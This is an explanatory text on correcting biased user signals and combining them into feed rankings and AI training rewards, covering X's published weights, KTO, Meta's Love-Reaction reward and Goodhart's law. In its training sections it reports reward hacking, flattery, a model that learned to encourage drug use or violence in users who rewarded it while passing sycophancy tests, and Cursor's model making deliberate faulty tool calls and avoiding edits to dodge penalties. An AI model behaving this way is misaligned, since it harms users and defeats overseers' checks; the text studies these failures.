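Small propensities do the most damage when they are underestimated. An engineer who took B's propensity to be 0.05 instead of 0.2 would calculate 1.8 clicks per examination, which is impossible. In simulations with data from Yahoo, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little harm and still beat ignoring the bias, but underestimating them could hurt performance. Clipping limits this damage by setting a minimum value for p. With a minimum of 0.25, each click on B counts four times instead of five, and B's corrected rate falls to 0.36. Clipping biases the results towards the uncorrected order but makes them less erratic. In the same simulations, the unweighted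 ranker did better on small datasets, but more data barely improved it. With more data, the weighted ranker approached the performance of one trained on complete ratings by human judges.

These methods have a weaker record when human judges assess the final ranking. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on logs from Baidu, a Chinese search engine that had released data on more than 1.2 billion search sessions. The dataset's creators had found that four correction methods did no better overall than ignoring position bias. But their tests had faults. A random order scored higher than any of their models, and one method used propensities copied from a software library instead of estimates for Baidu.

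Hager and colleagues cleaned part of the data, confirmed that results near the top had a clear advantage, and ran the comparison again. The corrections reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. The choice of training objective and the features used to describe each result made a larger difference.

The success on the scientific search engine does not contradict this, because it was measured by clicks. Experts may misjudge what a searcher wanted, and clicks may reflect an attractive title more than a useful page. The Baidu results do not show which explanation is right, but they are a reason to test a corrected ranking against something other than clicks.

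### Video length

Video length distorts watch time much as page length distorts dwell time. Suppose Ana watches 60 seconds of a ten-minute video and 12 seconds of a 15-second clip. She spent five times as long on the video, but watched only 10% of it, compared with 80% of the clip. A feed that ranks by seconds watched will favour long videos, while one that ranks by the share watched will favour short ones.

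One correction compares the time spent on each view with other views of videos of about the same length. A 60-second view of a ten-minute video scores 40 if it is longer than 40% of views of ten-minute videos. A 12-second view of a 15-second clip scores 55 if it is longer than 55% of views of 15-second clips. The recommender learns to predict these percentiles. An engineer can convert a predicted percentile back into seconds to forecast total viewing, but ranking videos by those seconds would bring back the original bias.

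Using percentiles assumes that the average long video is exactly as good as the average short one. If a user gets more from documentaries than from clips, the correction removes that preference along with the bias. One way to find out how much of the difference to remove is to ask a random sample of users which of two videos they would rather have seen. The watch times may also need correcting. On the app that Luo and colleagues studied, a finished video replays until the user scrolls, so a 15-second clip on an unattended phone can be recorded as several minutes of viewing.

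### Who gives a rating

The main problem with thumbs ratings is who responds. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. Users rate 1% of the satisfying answers, always with a thumbs-up, and 3% of the rest, always with a thumbs-down.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Observed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users rate 3% of the time | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Dissatisfied users rate 1% of the time | 80 | 20 | 80% |

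If the rating rate among dissatisfied users falls to 1%, approval rises from 57% to 80% even if the answers don't improve. A company could accidentally cause this by moving the thumbs-down button into a menu. The positive shares mentioned earlier for Claude and other products also include only people who rated.

The correction is simple if the two response rates are known:

true odds of satisfaction = observed odds × (rate for dissatisfied users / rate for satisfied users)

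In the first row, multiplying the observed odds of 80 to 60 by the ratio of rates, 3, gives 4 to 1, or 80% satisfied. But the log does not contain this ratio. If dissatisfied users are between one and five times as likely as satisfied users to rate, the same 140 ratings are consistent with satisfaction between 57% and 87%.

Joachims and colleagues suggest that their method extends to voluntary star ratings, and that propensities are easier to estimate there because the log shows exactly who rated, while a search log does not show exactly who looked. However, the chance of looking at a result depends largely on its position, which the search log records, whereas the chance of rating an answer depends partly on whether the user liked it. An analyst can adjust for known differences, such as how often each person uses the product, but two users who look identical in the log may still differ in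 how annoyed they are.

A survey of a random sample is therefore better evidence than a much larger number of voluntary ratings. Suppose the company asks 1,000 randomly chosen users, 600 reply and 480 of those are satisfied. Satisfaction among all 1,000 would be 48% if everyone who did not reply was dissatisfied, and 88% if they were all satisfied. The same calculation for the 140 voluntary ratings gives a range from 0.8% to 99.4%. Following up with people who did not reply, or offering them a small payment, would narrow the survey's range.

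### Users who know that their clicks count

Many people know roughly how a feed learns and use their clicks to shape it. Someone who loves a rare kind of music may press like on every post about it, even the dull ones, to get more. Ana may skip a celebrity story she would enjoy because she doesn't want her feed to fill up with celebrity stories. Her skip is poor evidence of what she wanted at that moment but fairly good evidence of what she wants on reflection.

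Some users also try to change what other people see. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other users' feeds. The sample is small and came from a website for paid survey-takers, so the exact share is uncertain. Some users do this to help creators whose work they believe a platform suppresses. For example, book readers on TikTok have organized campaigns to engage with marginalized authors.

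The paper's model shows when this can work. In the thriller and poetry example, suppose some thriller readers also give high ratings to a poetry book. If those ratings are high enough, the system keeps the poetry pattern and starts recommending poetry to the poetry readers. If the thriller readers raise their ratings too far, the system misclassifies them as poetry readers and their own recommendations get worse.

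Fedorova and colleagues also tried this on data from Goodreads, a website where people list the books they read. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books. With unaltered data, it mostly suggested popular books to readers with unusual tastes. The researchers then added a few niche books to the records of 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books. Recommendations for the niche readers they had targeted could improve significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A real campaign would struggle to recruit so many people, but the test shows that users can correct popularity bias from outside. People also use this method to do harm, by running fake accounts or organizing mass negative reviews.

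Propensity weighting doesn't correct for this, because these users saw the item and clicked on it. An analyst can compare the public signal with one that is harder to fake, such as whether someone who liked the book went on to read it. Total engagement is a poor warning sign because the extra clicks raise it. In the paper's model, a platform that aims for engagement gains from a campaign its users intend as a protest.

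### What the next model learns

A recommender's suggestions influence what people click, and those clicks train its next version. In an early study, Chaney and colleagues demonstrated this feedback loop by simulating communities of 100 users. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user picked one. Users had a good but imperfect idea of how much they would like each item, and favoured items near the top of the list, so the tenth item had to seem about six times as valuable as the first to compete with it.

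The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one that knew each user's true preferences. They trained the recommenders either once after 50 rounds or in every round after the tenth. To measure how alike two users had become, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people each pick ten items and have five in common, the result is 5/15, or 0.33.

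When the recommender was trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the difference faded. When it was trained repeatedly, the difference kept growing, but users didn't like what they chose correspondingly more. Recommending the most popular items made the whole community most alike. Users who got less value from the recommendations generally also became more like their nearest neighbours, which suggests that the system was pushing them towards other people's choices. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to account for past recommendations made users less alike and gave them more value.

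*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a tool for such simulations, repeated the study with 400 trials of each recommender and got broadly similar results. It then added creators who make more of whatever users have just chosen. Each creator's output became narrower over time, even when recommendations were random, though this is partly built into the rule the creators follow. Both studies show that retraining can have these effects under their assumptions, including fixed tastes, but not how large the effects are on a real platform.

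Luo and colleagues studied a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the company asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the app raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in her feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

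The campaign had the opposite of its stated effect. While it ran, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use disappeared after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, and the boost affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical daily feed. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect, as expected if the boost worked as intended.

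The researchers argue that the reminders forced the recommender to explore. It had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to determine whether they liked them. Those users' reactions to the reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender changed what it showed them afterwards. In support of this, the boosted group's feeds shifted towards categories that fans of celebrity content also tended to see, such as games and anime, and away from categories such as news and cars. The shift lasted after the boost ended. The boost did not cover live broadcasts, and viewing of them did not increase. This counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

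Because the company assigned users at random, the boost almost certainly raised viewing. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers did not observe the recommender model itself and used the feeds to infer what it had learned. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in the feed rose by 3.9% of its usual level, but the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%, which is odd if the recommender had mainly discovered a taste for celebrities. The reminders may instead have started a habit of watching at night. The app takes the time of day into account, so if night-time feeds usually contain more games and anime, extra night viewing alone would change the mix. The theory also predicts the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not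 statistically significant.

Under either explanation, a test that ended with the campaign would have missed weeks of extra viewing. The comparison may understate the effect, because the recommender learns from users in general, and some of what it learned from the boosted group may have changed other users' feeds. A company that runs such a campaign should record which displays it boosted, so that engineers can account for them when they train the next model.

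The corrections in this section estimate what users would do if the system showed them something else, or what they would say if everyone responded. The corrected rates for items A and B predict that more people would click on B if both had the same position, even if B is clickbait. On the video app, perfect propensities would have helped the company predict which videos would keep people watching at 3 a.m. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the extra viewing was good for users, and suggest that future studies combine such experiments with surveys or measures of well-being.

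## Combining signals into a ranking score or a training reward

To rank a feed, a company has to decide how much a reply counts compared with a like or a complaint, even if it can predict every click and reply perfectly. The developer of a chat assistant faces a similar decision when adding a reward for thumbs-ups to rewards for accuracy and safety.

### How one weight can decide the order

In symbols, the usual ranking score is

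score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the chance that this user takes the action, and each w is a weight the company chooses. Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023. Arvind Narayanan calls this the first time a major social media platform had released its engagement formula (*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

The table applies three of the 2023 weights to two posts from Ana's feed, with invented probabilities.

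| Action | Weight | Friend's photograph: chance | Adds | Stranger's post on the rail strike: chance | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 0.150 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 5% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 0.135 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Total | | | 0.335 | | 0.450 |

The strike post ranks first, although Ana is six times as likely to like the photograph. If w is the weight on a reply, the photograph scores 0.20 + 0.01w and the strike post scores 0.045 + 0.03w, so the strike post ranks higher whenever w is above 7.75. The formula also gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

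Other weights were even larger. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75 retweets. Reporting a post counted for about −369, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. At that weight, a 0.1% chance that Ana reports the strike post would cut its score from 0.450 to 0.081 and put the photograph first.

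Companies change these weights often. Narayanan notes that Twitter stored them separately from the code for that reason, and had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote. CSMaP reported that a plain reply counted as much as 27 retweets, while the updated list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 13.5. If both are right, Twitter halved the weight soon after publishing it.

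Multiplying a post's score also doesn't necessarily multiply its reach by the same amount. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warns that their reach may have risen by more or less than that. Doubling a post's score makes no difference to its reach if the post was already ranked first, or if it still ranks too low for anyone to scroll to it.

### How X ranked posts in 2026

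X now uses a single transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants, to predict the user's reactions to every candidate post. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports researchers' criticism that the code X released in January 2026 was of little use for understanding the feed.

On 13 August 2026 X added the weights themselves. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in the Russian technology press.

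| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the post | 0.4 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X's ranking score multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight, which is 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. The report's weight is so large because the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If Ana has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012. With a weight of −0.5, the possible report would have no practical effect. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468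 likes, and X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this.

Each weight therefore both compensates for how rare an action is and reflects how much the company values it. Multiplying each weight by the typical probability of its action shows what a feed favours, but those probabilities for real users can't be found from the code alone.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, covers the rest of the calculation. Its figures match Antipov's where the two overlap. The model makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds the user will look at it, and each predicted second adds 0.004 to the score. If the user and the author follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts increases by 15. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that change in July. After the sum,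 the system multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted.

Applying these rules swaps the order of Ana's two posts twice. The example uses the same probabilities as the first table and adds predicted viewing times of 2 and 48 seconds.

| Step | Friend's photograph | Stranger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes, reposts and replies at the 2026 weights | 0.250 | 0.195 |
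| Add predicted viewing time | 0.258 | 0.387 |
| Add 15 to the reply weight for the friend | 0.408 | 0.387 |
| Multiply the stranger's score by 0.75 | 0.408 | 0.290 |

The arithmetic leaves out more than fifty other predictions, and the model may rescale viewing time before using it. But the example shows why a single published weight is little help in predicting the final order. The friend's photograph ranks first because of a bonus on replies, even though Ana has only a 1% chance of replying to it.

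X's limit on posts by one author is another multiplier. If k posts by the same author already rank higher, the next one's score is multiplied by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

so the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. A further step moves similar posts apart. These rules correct for something the weighted sum cannot see, because it scores each post as if the others were not there.

Viewing time is the most questionable addition, and it shares the problems of dwell time in search. Narayanan praised the 2023 formula for leaving it out, arguing that people stare at content they would never choose to share or endorse. X has since moved further towards using it. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) describes the effect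 on feeds as uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check all of this. X withheld the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, and published settings may differ from those in use on a given day. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, likewise describes models and signals that change frequently. Facebook now lets people type what they want to see more or less of, and combines this text with what it has inferred from their behaviour, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026).

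### Training on pairs from a chat log

An engineer can immediately change what people see in a feed by editing its ranking weights. But an assistant's behaviour changes only through training, so the developer first has to turn the logged clicks, edits and ratings into training examples.

The most convenient example is a pair of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. A side-by-side test supplies this directly, and the developer can put each answer on the left or right at random to cancel any habit of picking one side. A regeneration supplies a pair if the user could see both answers and kept one. Direct preference optimization, the method that CoRLL applies to edits, then trains the assistant by making this quantity as small as possible:

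loss = −log σ(β × [h(better) − h(worse)])

Here h is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability now and its probability when training began. If the model is now twice as likely to give an answer, h is log 2, or 0.69, and if it is half as likely, h is −0.69. A larger value of the constant β keeps the model closer to where it started. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

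The main advantage of pairs is that both answers respond to the same request, so the difficulty of the question doesn't skew the comparison. But pairs from regenerations come mostly from requests where something went wrong or the user wanted variety. A developer who trains only on these pairs learns little about the much larger number of requests whose answers users didn't regenerate.

### Training on a thumbs rating alone

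Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed in 2024, does not need paired comparisons. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

In words, KTO makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely, measures both against how far the model has moved in general, and loses interest in an answer once it has moved a long way. In symbols, a rated answer has the value

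λ₊ × σ(β × [h − z]) for a thumbs-up

λ₋ × σ(β × [z − h]) for a thumbs-down

and training raises the average value over all rated answers. The h is the same as before. The reference point z is the average of h over the answers that the new model tends to give, a measure of overall drift called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Developers estimate it roughly from each batch of data.

With β = 1 and z held at 0.1, an approved answer starts with a value of 0.475. Doubling its probability raises the value to 0.644, a gain of 0.169. The next doubling adds 0.14, and the one after that adds less than 0.10. These shrinking gains limit how much one enthusiastic or mistaken rating can change the model.

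KTO's two λ constants balance the weight of thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. If a product collects three thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, setting λ₊ to 1 and λ₋ to 3 gives both the same total weight. This does not correct for differences between users who rate and users who don't. A product with only a positive button, such as a heart, has a worse problem, because KTO also needs bad examples and the button provides none.

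KTO also doesn't compare answers to the same request, as paired methods do. If Ana asks whether her landlord owes her compensation and the honest answer is no, she may give it a thumbs-down. If she were comparing two replies to her question, she might see that both say no. KTO instead treats the rejected answer as a bad example, and training makes the assistant less likely to give honest answers of that kind.

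### Adding user reactions to other rewards

A developer can also train a separate model to predict users' reactions and add its output to other scores. For an answer to a request, the reward might be

R = w_H × H + w_S × S + w_U × U − β × drift

where H is a helpfulness score, S a safety score, U the predicted chance that the user reacts positively, and drift the distance from the original model. This is the feed's weighted sum again, except that it now decides what the assistant learns to write.

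It is just as sensitive to one weight. Ana's brother, also invented, asks an assistant whether his business plan is ready. A frank answer scores 0.80 for helpfulness and has a 2% chance of a heart, while a flattering one scores 0.70 and has a 5% chance. If the two are equally safe and w_H is 1, the frank answer gets the higher combined score as long as w_U is below about 3.3. Hearts are so rare that a developer might need a weight about that large for the term to matter at all. X's engineers had the same difficulty with reports.

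Another drawback of adding safety to the sum is that an answer with enough predicted hearts can make up for a lower safety score. A developer who wants to avoid this can set a minimum safety score and compare only the answers that meet it.

### Longer conversations as the goal

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes a clear case of training for engagement on Chai, a platform where people talk to chatbots mainly for company and entertainment. The researchers automatically labelled past responses by what users did next, such as continuing the conversation, and trained a reward model to predict those labels. The chatbot then wrote several candidate responses to each message, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

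In tests of the method on groups of 10,000 new users a day, average conversation length rose by up to 70%. For a chatbot based on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%. Users were assigned to groups at random, so the method probably caused the increases. But both results measure use, and the reward model was also trained on use, so the experiment could not have shown whether the extra conversation left people better off.

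Picking the best of four candidates has a fairly mild effect, because no response can become more than four times as likely as it was before. Training the chatbot's own parameters on the same reward has no such limit.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several training goals using public logs from BlenderBot, a social chatbot made by Meta. They estimated the quality of each response from later human messages, using signals such as length, sentiment and the user's reaction. Human evaluators judged the resulting models' responses to be better than the baseline's. However, optimizing for conversation length could produce more controversial or unfriendly responses, while optimizing for positive sentiment or reactions could reduce them.

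This is useful evidence because the data and task stayed the same while the goal changed. Arguments keep conversations going, as Ana's feed also suggests, so message counts can't distinguish an argument from a conversation the user enjoys. The sentiment goal looks safer in this comparison, but it rewards a chatbot for keeping people cheerful even when they need to hear bad news.

### Hearts and thumbs as the goal

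In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a response would get a Love Reaction, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, Love Reactions rose by as much as 28%. P[Love] also predicted which versions of the assistant would get more Love Reactions, so a developer could use it to screen versions before showing them to users.

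The gain affects few answers. If 50 in 10,000 responses got a heart before, 64 would get one afterwards, and the count doesn't directly measure the quality of the other 9,936. The paper also reports reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways the designers did not intend, and concludes that the objectives must be balanced carefully. For instance, an assistant could collect hearts by ending every answer with an affectionate goodbye. OpenAI had a related problem the same year and withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update flattered users.

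Williams and colleagues trained a model without the other rewards. They ran several rounds of KTO, each time collecting thumbs ratings from simulated users on the newest version of the model. They began with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 that behaved well in almost all of the tests. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

The simulated users rewarded such answers by design, so the experiment does not show how often real ratings would have this effect. Even when only 2% of users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them from background details and gave them such advice, while treating the others normally. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no deterioration.

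### Accepted code as the goal

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains on what programmers do with its suggestions. Its Tab feature proposes the next edit, which the programmer accepts with a key or ignores. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company describes how it taught the model when to stay silent. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

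0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Without a penalty for rejection, it would gain by suggesting something all the time.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and ignore 49 instead of 70. Programmers therefore benefit from fewer interruptions rather than more useful code. Liang and colleagues also found, in a different editor, that much accepted code disappears within minutes.

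Cursor used later evidence for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes collecting users' responses, training on them and releasing a new version in as little as five hours. In live tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by about 2%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%.

The post describes two failures. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make a faulty call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as bad examples. Later the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Its rate of editing fell sharply before Cursor changed the reward. In both cases the average reward would have looked healthy,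 and the problem was visible only in counts of what the model was doing.

### Making the choices and catching mistakes

Developers choosing signals have to trade quantity against closeness to the outcome. Acceptances arrive within seconds and by the million, which makes small improvements detectable, but code that survives for a week is much better evidence that it was useful. A developer can train on acceptances and use code survival as a check. The first sign of trouble is usually a gap between the two, such as a 10% rise in acceptances with no rise in surviving code. Another sign is growth in a category that the reward leaves out, such as Composer's faulty tool calls.

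A rare action needs a large weight to have any influence on the score, but a large weight also multiplies the prediction model's errors. At X's August weight of 20, if the model overestimates by one percentage point the chance that Ana copies a post's link, the post's score rises by 0.20, as much as it would from a 40-point increase in the chance that she likes it. Engineers can track how much each action contributes to the scores of the top ten posts. If replies account for most of the total, and mutes and "Not interested" clicks rise along with them, the weight on replies is probably too high. In an AI assistant, the equivalent sign of a badly weighted signal is a habit that spreads across unrelated answers, such as praising the question or inviting the user to keep chatting.

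Frequent retraining has a technical justification. The kind of reinforcement learning that Cursor uses for Tab works best on suggestions from the current model, and the company needed about an hour and a half to two hours to release a version and collect enough data for the next step. Fast updates also let a recommender adapt to the news or a user's new hobby. But if it takes a week to see whether code survives and a new version appears every five hours, developers will release 33 more versions before they get the first result. They can keep a small random group of users on an old version for comparison. If each release looks slightly better than the last but the newest version does no better than the old one after a month, that suggests the updates are fitting noise or novelty.

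The hardest choice to make in advance is how strongly to optimize. Weak optimization makes little use of a good signal, and the 28% rise in Love Reactions shows that stronger optimization can produce more of what the developer asked for. But it also moves the model towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The first sign of over-optimization is often that predicted reactions keep rising after real ones stop. If P[Love] predicts Love Reactions on 3% of answers and users give them on 1.5%, the model has probably found answers that P[Love] overrates.

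Comparing predicted ratings with actual ones doesn't catch harmful answers that users really do like, because the two can agree perfectly. Williams and colleagues trained until simulated satisfaction stopped rising and then evaluated the version with the highest satisfaction, as they expect developers would do in practice. To catch such answers, a developer would have to read samples from each stage of training, including conversations with the users who give the most positive ratings, and be willing to release an earlier version with a lower score.

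## Predicting when a signal will part from welfare

To predict when optimizing a signal will harm users, a developer has to ask what raises the signal other than value to users. The best-known warning is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's more familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

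Taken literally, this would rule out optimizing any measure. In practice, some signals hold up well under optimization and others fail badly, and simple models can help predict which signals will fail.

### Value and pull

Suppose a post's signal S is the sum of its value to the user, V, and its pull, T. Pull is whatever attracts clicks or viewing time without benefiting the user, such as a misleading headline. It also costs her something, such as time, so her welfare W falls by c for each unit of pull:

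S = V + T

W = V − cT

All the quantities are differences from the average post. Assume that V and T are independent and follow normal distributions with variances σV² and σT². A high signal can come from either, and on average each contributes in proportion to its variance:

E[V | S = s] = s × σV² / (σV² + σT²)

E[T | S = s] = s × σT² / (σV² + σT²)

Subtracting c times the expected pull from the expected value gives

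E[W | S = s] = s × (σV² − cσT²) / (σV² + σT²)

If c is 0.5 and σV² and σT² are both 1, the slope is 0.5/2 = 0.25, so a post with a signal of 4 leaves the user 1 unit better off on average. If σT² is 4 instead, the slope is −1/5 = −0.2, and a post with the same signal leaves her 0.8 units worse off on average.

The posts have the same value in both cases, but their pull varies more in one than in the other. A product can move from one case to the other after launch. If three editors write all of a site's headlines in the same style, pull hardly varies. Once publishers test dozens of headlines for each article, some posts have far more pull than others, and the ranking puts them at the top. A test on the old posts would have shown that the signal was useful.

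Selecting from more posts makes the gain or loss in welfare larger. With the less varied pull, showing the post with the highest signal out of 10 raises expected welfare by 0.54, and choosing from 100 raises it by 0.89. With the more varied pull, the same choices lower it by 0.69 and 1.12, respectively.

Under these assumptions, optimizing the signal helps as long as σV² is greater than cσT². If pull is harmless (c = 0), the slope is always positive but less than 1, so the top posts are good but not as good as their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this shortfall regressional Goodhart, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant.

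Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general formula for normal distributions, which allows the goal and the error to be correlated and gives the same slope here. They also show that the correlation between signal and goal disappears among the very highest scores, even when those scores still go with better outcomes. In the example with a slope of 0.25, the correlation between signal and welfare is 0.32 across all posts but about 0.10 among the top 1%, even though those top posts are still 0.94 units better than average. An engineer who looks only at these posts could wrongly conclude that the signal is useless.

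### When only the extreme fails

Extreme pull is very rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one, where a signal that works for most posts can fail at the top of the ranking.

Suppose we have 10,000 posts like those in the first case, with c = 0.5 and both variances equal to 1, but ten of them have a pull of 8. The correlation between signal and welfare across all the posts is 0.29, only slightly lower than the 0.32 without those ten. The 800 posts with the highest signals are on average 0.6 units better than a typical post. But a feed that shows only the ten posts with the highest signals will almost certainly show the ten extreme posts, which leave the user about 4 units worse off.

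*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If error is independent of value and has a much heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average value back to that of a random choice, because extremely high scores almost always come from extremely large errors. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and value has no upper limit, average value keeps rising instead. The model assumes that pull doesn't reduce the user's welfare. When it does, as in the example above, welfare falls below that of a random choice.

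El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if value has an upper limit and the error has a heavy tail, average value first rises as selection gets stronger and then falls sharply. They suggest a rough limit on selection for such errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, a designer should not select more narrowly than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. This limit is much too strict when errors are normally distributed. A signal can also remain excellent if value has a heavier tail than the error, as when a few posts are worth far more than all the others.

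The tail matters for training assistants too, because developers often rely on a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a particular answer earns an extra reward of a million, and the assistant learns to give it once in every 100,000 replies. The average reward rises by 10, but almost all of the assistant's behaviour stays the same, so the penalty is small. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed rewards make this possible in general. They also tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But they warn that future rewards may differ, and that errors in practice are probably not independent of value.

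Designers can prevent this failure by capping the score. A predicted chance of a thumbs-up can't exceed 1, but viewing time has no limit, so a video that plays for four hours in an empty room can outweigh hundreds of ordinary views. A cap doesn't help if the slope is already negative at ordinary amounts of pull.

### Two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a conflict within the user. It compares the user to a party guest who eats from a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will take it away. When the host sees that the bowl is empty, he may refill it.

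In their model, each item on a feed has a probability p of holding the user's impulsive self, which then continues to the next item automatically. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes up time that would have been worth 1 to her if spent on something else.

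The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − 1. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, each with a net value of −1. This gives

utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If her expected utility is negative, she does not visit at all.

Suppose v = 3 and q = 0.5, so the reflective self wants two items and gains 4 from them. The table shows what happens when the platform chooses more absorbing content, first if the content's value stays the same and then if it rises with p.

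| Chance of holding the impulsive self (p) | Items per visit | Utility if v stays at 3 | Utility if v is 3 + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | She stays away | She stays away |

If value stays the same, every increase in engagement makes the user worse off. A company that read longer visits as satisfaction would see steady improvement until she suddenly quit. Engagement is highest at p = 0.8, where she gets nothing from her visits.

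If more absorbing content is also better, as with a well-made documentary, engagement and utility rise together until p reaches 0.5. Engagement then keeps rising until about p = 0.88, by which point utility has fallen back to zero. In the first four rows, visits are equally long whether or not value rises with p, so the company can't tell from visit length which case applies.

Engagement and utility can also diverge when the user isn't acting on impulse. Suppose a guide to repairing a boiler takes two videos, each worth 3, for a utility of 4. A creator who stretches it to four videos worth 1.8 each doubles engagement but cuts utility to 3.2. An assistant that spreads one answer over several messages has the same effect. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more absorbing than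 the best content or holds her interest for longer with less value per item.

Maximizing engagement remains a good strategy when nothing is very absorbing and all the content has about the same value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v is always within 0.1 of 3, and the best content keeps users for two items, the theorem limits the loss in utility to about 0.56 out of about 4.

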